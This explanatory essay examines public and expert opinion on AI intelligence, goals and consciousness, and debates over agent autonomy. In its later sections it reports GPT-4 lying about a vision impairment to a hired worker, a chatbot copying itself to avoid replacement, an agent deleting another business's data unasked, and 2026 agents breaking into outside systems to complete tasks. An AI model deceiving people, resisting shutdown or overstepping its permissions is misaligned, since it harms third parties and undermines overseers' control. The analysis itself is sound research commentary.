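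A difference in ratings could still come from an extra ability. A robot that decides what to look for can do something that an ordinary robot may be unable to do, and observers would be right to take that into account. To remove this difference, the researchers could tell everyone that the robot can pick its own target and also accepts requests. The only difference would then be whether the robot or the operator chose the target on this occasion. A person who still rated the robot lower when the operator chose would be objecting to where the goal came from.

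People might also judge the robot by the target it chooses, since looking for a battery is sensible when its own is running low, but looking for a teaspoon is not. Using several targets, and giving both groups the same ones, would show how much the quality of the goal matters. The questionnaire would need separate questions about intelligence and feelings, because the Corion experiments suggest that people readily infer one trait from another. Adding a human searcher, who either picks the target or follows instructions, would show whether people apply the same standard to humans and robots.

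Such a study would have to be much larger than the ones with robots. If the effect were as small as that of autonomy on perceived harm in the first Corion experiment, detecting it reliably would take about 200 people per group. An average could also hide a disagreement like the one between people who judge by strategy and people who judge by outcome. If only a third of people care who chose the goal, and it changes their ratings by 0.6 standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.2 standard deviations, which takes about 400 people per group to detect. Showing every participant both kinds of robot would make it easier to identify the people who care, but also easier for participants to guess what the study was about.

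## Public and expert opinion on machine intelligence and goals

Survey researchers rarely ask whether a machine is less intelligent because somebody else chose its goal. They more often ask whether machines can think, have their own goals, are conscious, or will overtake people. Someone can say yes to one of these questions and no to the others without contradicting themselves, so the exact wording matters a lot.

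### Thinking and deciding on goals

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs a series of surveys called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 to what extent they thought the language models of the time had each of 14 capacities. The sample matched the census on age, income, education and several other characteristics.

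In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), respondents rated AI models on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 57.7 for "thinking analytically", 42.8 for "having their own motivations" and 41.6 for "deciding their own goals".

The score for deciding goals is surprisingly high, because in 2023 ChatGPT mostly answered one message at a time and people chose nearly everything it worked on. Some participants may have been thinking of subgoals, and others may have picked a number near the middle because they didn't know. Even so, much of the public seems to have been less sure that people set machines' goals than critics like Daeyeol Lee, who treat it as obvious.

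The 2023 survey also shows which answers tended to go together. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying opinions, called factors, that could explain people's answers to many questions. Each question has a loading on each factor, which is near 1 if the answers follow that opinion closely and near 0 if they hardly follow it at all.

| Capacity | Self-direction | Thinking and getting on with people | Feeling |
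| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding their own goals | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Having their own motivations | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Seeking power | 0.86 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Thinking analytically | 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.31 |
| Being rational | −0.02 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Being friendly with humans | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Having feelings | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Participants seem to have treated analytical thinking and deciding goals as largely separate. If most people believed that a machine needs its own goals to think, we would expect a closer link between the two. This is only indirect evidence about intelligence, because a critic could agree that a model thinks analytically and still refuse to call it intelligent.

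The 2023 survey can't be used to estimate how many people would refuse to call machines intelligent, because participants first read a definition of robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans".

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey of 200 US adults, comes closer to asking this question. Participants attributed social intelligence to current AI agents based on behaviour they could observe, as people did when they judged the mice in the maze films. An agent's behaviour usually doesn't reveal who chose its goal, so people who judge this way may never consider who chose it.

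AI researchers may be harder to convince, since fewer than a third of those in the 2025 survey of definitions considered the language systems of the time intelligent.

### Working towards a goal

A machine can work towards a goal without having decided on it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 Americans read short descriptions of AI systems, animals, objects and people, and rated how far each could "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". The study averaged the two ratings into an agency score.

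An adult human scored 93.7 out of 100 and a rock scored 4.0. The 14 AI systems ranged from 21.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.4 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and war. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from a toddler's.

AlphaZero and Cicero, the two game-playing programs on the list, both scored higher than ChatGPT. People had chosen both programs' goals very precisely, since the rules of a game define what counts as winning. Participants had read that AlphaZero could beat the best human players and that Cicero could compete with them, which probably mattered more to them than who had picked the game.

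These ratings predate the 2026 models. A more recent study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) used the same two questions. Its participants were 199 Americans with university degrees, who acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits about AI and then rated how far the AI systems they used in their own lives could "make plans and work towards goals".

In one of the lawsuits, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system finds that the server is full and deletes old data without asking, but most of that data belongs to another business. This is a simple case of a machine using a method nobody approved to pursue a goal someone gave it.

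Participants gave the AI some of the fault in 37% of their judgements of this case. Across all the cases, 36% of participants blamed the AI at least once. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but wrote that it could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it.

The jurors who blamed the AI apparently didn't think that a human request made humans solely responsible. They held the machine responsible for its method, much as someone might credit a machine for finding a proof that a person asked for. But most participants never blamed the AI, and those who did could have been using "fault" to describe what went wrong rather than to judge a mind.

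People who gave AI higher agency scores did not clearly blame it more. The correlation was 0.12, and the data were also consistent with no relationship. But the agency scores were not very reliable, which could make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

Both studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the AIMS survey in late 2024 to 1,510 Prolific users and to 1,099 people who represented the US population more closely. The Prolific users attributed less mind to AI, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Of the Prolific users, 64% had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group.

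Differences in age, politics and experience with AI didn't explain the gap in perceived mind, so researchers can't find out what the public thinks just by adjusting Prolific results for them. The low agency scores may partly reflect who took part.

### Consciousness

Most people doubt that machines are conscious, and their doubts changed surprisingly little as the machines improved. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 20% of Americans said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, meaning that they could have positive and negative experiences, and 10% said that ChatGPT was. The 20% figure was about the same as in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. In the representative sample from late 2024, 17% said that some were sentient, 45% said that none were, and 38% were not sure.

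The drop from 20% to 17% is small enough to be due to chance. The share of the public who think machines can feel didn't grow, even though ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar and capable.

In the 2026 study of mock jurors, 66% of participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at exactly zero. Nguyen and colleagues used different questions and an unusually educated sample, so this result doesn't mean that belief in machine consciousness has fallen.

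In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults about subjective experience in AI systems, and they published the results in 2025. Respondents gave probabilities instead of answering yes or no.

| Question | Median researcher | Median member of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI with subjective experience exists by 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
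| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it never exists | 10% | 25% |

The public thought it slightly more likely that such systems already existed, but also more likely that they never would exist. A median of 5% is compatible with 17% of people answering "yes" in the AIMS survey, because most people who put the chance at 5% would presumably answer "no" or "not sure".

Researchers can therefore expect machines to become conscious this century without thinking that present ones are.

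### Overtaking people

In the AIMS surveys, the public's typical forecasts put human-level AI, general intelligence and superintelligence two to five years away. In 2023, the researchers deliberately left these terms undefined, so respondents who forecast "general intelligence" may have meant anything from a good chatbot to a machine that can do every job.

The 2023 medians also leave out people who thought the technology would never arrive. Suppose five people answer 2 years, 4 years, 10 years, never and never. The median of the three numbers is 4 years, but the median of all five answers is 10 years. The published forecasts may therefore make the public seem more confident than it was.

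The same survey included a question borrowed from the polling company YouGov about how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people", with one possible answer being that it already is. A critic who thinks real intelligence requires one's own goals could consider AI very unlikely to become more intelligent than people and still expect machines to outperform people at almost everything.

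A question about a particular ability avoids that problem. On 21 November 2026, the day after Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. Someone can answer yes and still believe that people must choose the problems.

Expert forecasts are more cautious. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined answers implied a 50% chance that by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than "general intelligence" as Chen and colleagues used the term in Nature.

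In a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in a March 2025 report.

This figure comes from a question about how to build a future system, though people often cite it as evidence that experts don't consider today's machines intelligent. A researcher could have been impressed by existing models and still have expected general intelligence to need a new idea. The term "current approach" is also unclear. Developers have since relied more on training models with rewards, and respondents may disagree about whether this scales up an old method or adds a new one.

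Both expert surveys predate the 2026 models, and some of the 76% may well have changed their minds since. The Riemann proof doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, though, because proving theorems is only one kind of task. A new survey would have to specify whether general intelligence includes choosing goals. Otherwise, two researchers who agree about what machines will be able to do could give opposite answers.

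### Moltbook and its human prompters

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Agents seemed to debate their own consciousness and to found a religion, Crustafarianism. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent or a person. MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "peak AI theater" and quoted Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai, who said that people were involved at every step, from setting up the agents to prompting them.

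These discoveries were a good reason to stop treating the posts as evidence of what the agents wanted. If a user tells an agent to start a religion, the religion is little evidence of the agent's interests. But an agent that received only the topic still had to invent the beliefs and write the posts, so it deserves some credit for them. If a person wrote the posts while pretending to be an agent, the posts are not evidence of any agent's abilities.

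In July 2026, Nautilus described older stories about AI that also became less alarming once people knew about the human prompts behind them. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), so it hired a person to solve it and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and given it an account on an odd-jobs site, a credit card and a false name.

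The Nautilus article concludes, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." In this case, the prompts explain GPT-4's apparent desire and most of its plan, but GPT-4 made up the excuse about its eyesight. The article attributes the excuse to the model producing a statistically likely answer, but inventing an excuse that people believe takes some skill, whatever process produced it.

Nautilus also discusses a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server when it was about to be replaced. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, presented this as evidence that the chatbot didn't want to be shut down. But researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost". When Nautilus asked Hinton about this, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

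Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disagreed. She pointed out that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop her. That is a good reply to the idea that intelligent agents must pursue power without limit, but it is less effective against Hinton's claim about survival, because a person fetching coffee does look before crossing the road. Even if Hinton is right, survival would only be a subgoal of something people had asked for.

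### Two readings of the summer incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. Nobody had told them to do this, so the incidents were harder to explain by pointing to a prompt.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu says he thinks AI is like a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work. The most common view, he says, is that it is like a supercar with a mind of its own that tries to take over from a less capable driver. He says OpenAI's agents "persistently pursued the goals they were given", and that training had taught them to chase scores too hard.

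The agents' recorded reasoning gives his interpretation some support. They wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Anthropic similarly blamed its own incidents on a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". A model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acted, and Anthropic was judging its own product. Still, an agent that wanted freedom for its own sake would have had little reason to mention the task.

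The two readings also predict different behavior. If agents break rules only to get a high score, they should mostly stop when they can get that score honestly. If they do it to escape or gain power, they should sometimes break rules even when this doesn't help with the task, or when they have no task. In Szeider's small experiment with unassigned agents, none asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running, but those models were older and had far fewer opportunities to cause trouble.

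Acemoglu also suspects that retraining one model for many different tasks may make it more likely to malfunction, though he says nobody can know for sure. His reading of the incidents doesn't depend on this suspicion, since a very reliable machine could also pursue a badly chosen score too hard.

In November, Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, asked whether AI had "a mind of its own now". She suggested that agents may treat restrictions as obstacles to remove, or may choose badly when instructions conflict, and noted that neither explanation requires consciousness or a desire for freedom. She also reported that Hinton is sure AI has become conscious, while the philosopher David Chalmers thinks it probably hasn't yet. Their disagreement doesn't help us tell whether an agent is chasing an assigned score or pursuing goals that nobody gave it, because it could do either whether or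 not it is conscious.

The readings may also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose training has given a model a lasting tendency to finish tasks even if that means breaking rules. People assigned each task, but nobody chose the tendency, and it would appear in many different jobs, as the accountant's honesty did. The model would then be pursuing a human-given goal with a recklessness that was arguably its own.

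### Danger and intelligence in the polls

Polls from the months after the incidents found a lot of worry about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Some of the 73% may have been thinking of criminals who use AI as a tool. CBS News avoided this ambiguity by asking separately about machines that act on their own and people who misuse them.

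It is difficult to say how much the incidents contributed to these worries. In a Center Square poll from early June, before the incidents, 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights (The Lion's *Poll*, 2026). But the question was about how people should treat AI, not how dangerous or intelligent it is, and someone might want to keep a machine under control because she thinks it is intelligent.

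The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about the growing use of AI for several years. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Because half of Americans were already more concerned than excited a year before the incidents, a poll that found the same level afterwards would not show that the incidents had increased concern.

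People can also become more afraid of machines without thinking they are more intelligent. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who attributed more mind to language models tended to see AI as less threatening, probably in large part because the mind score included items such as being friendly and upholding human values. In the Corion experiments, by contrast, Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an assistant as independent made people attribute more mind to it and see AI as slightly more harmful.

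Someone who thinks AI could hack a bank by itself must credit it with some technical ability. But people can also fear a machine because it is unreliable. A reader convinced by Acemoglu might fear AI more and be less impressed by its intelligence.

To find out what changed, pollsters could repeat the 2023 questions about analytical thinking and deciding goals, alongside a question about danger. If only the score for deciding goals rose, that would suggest that people had come to see machines as more independent but no cleverer. The samples would need to be fairly large. CBS News gave a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Because the errors of two such polls combine, a change would have to exceed about 3.5 points (2.5 × √2) before chance became an unlikely explanation.
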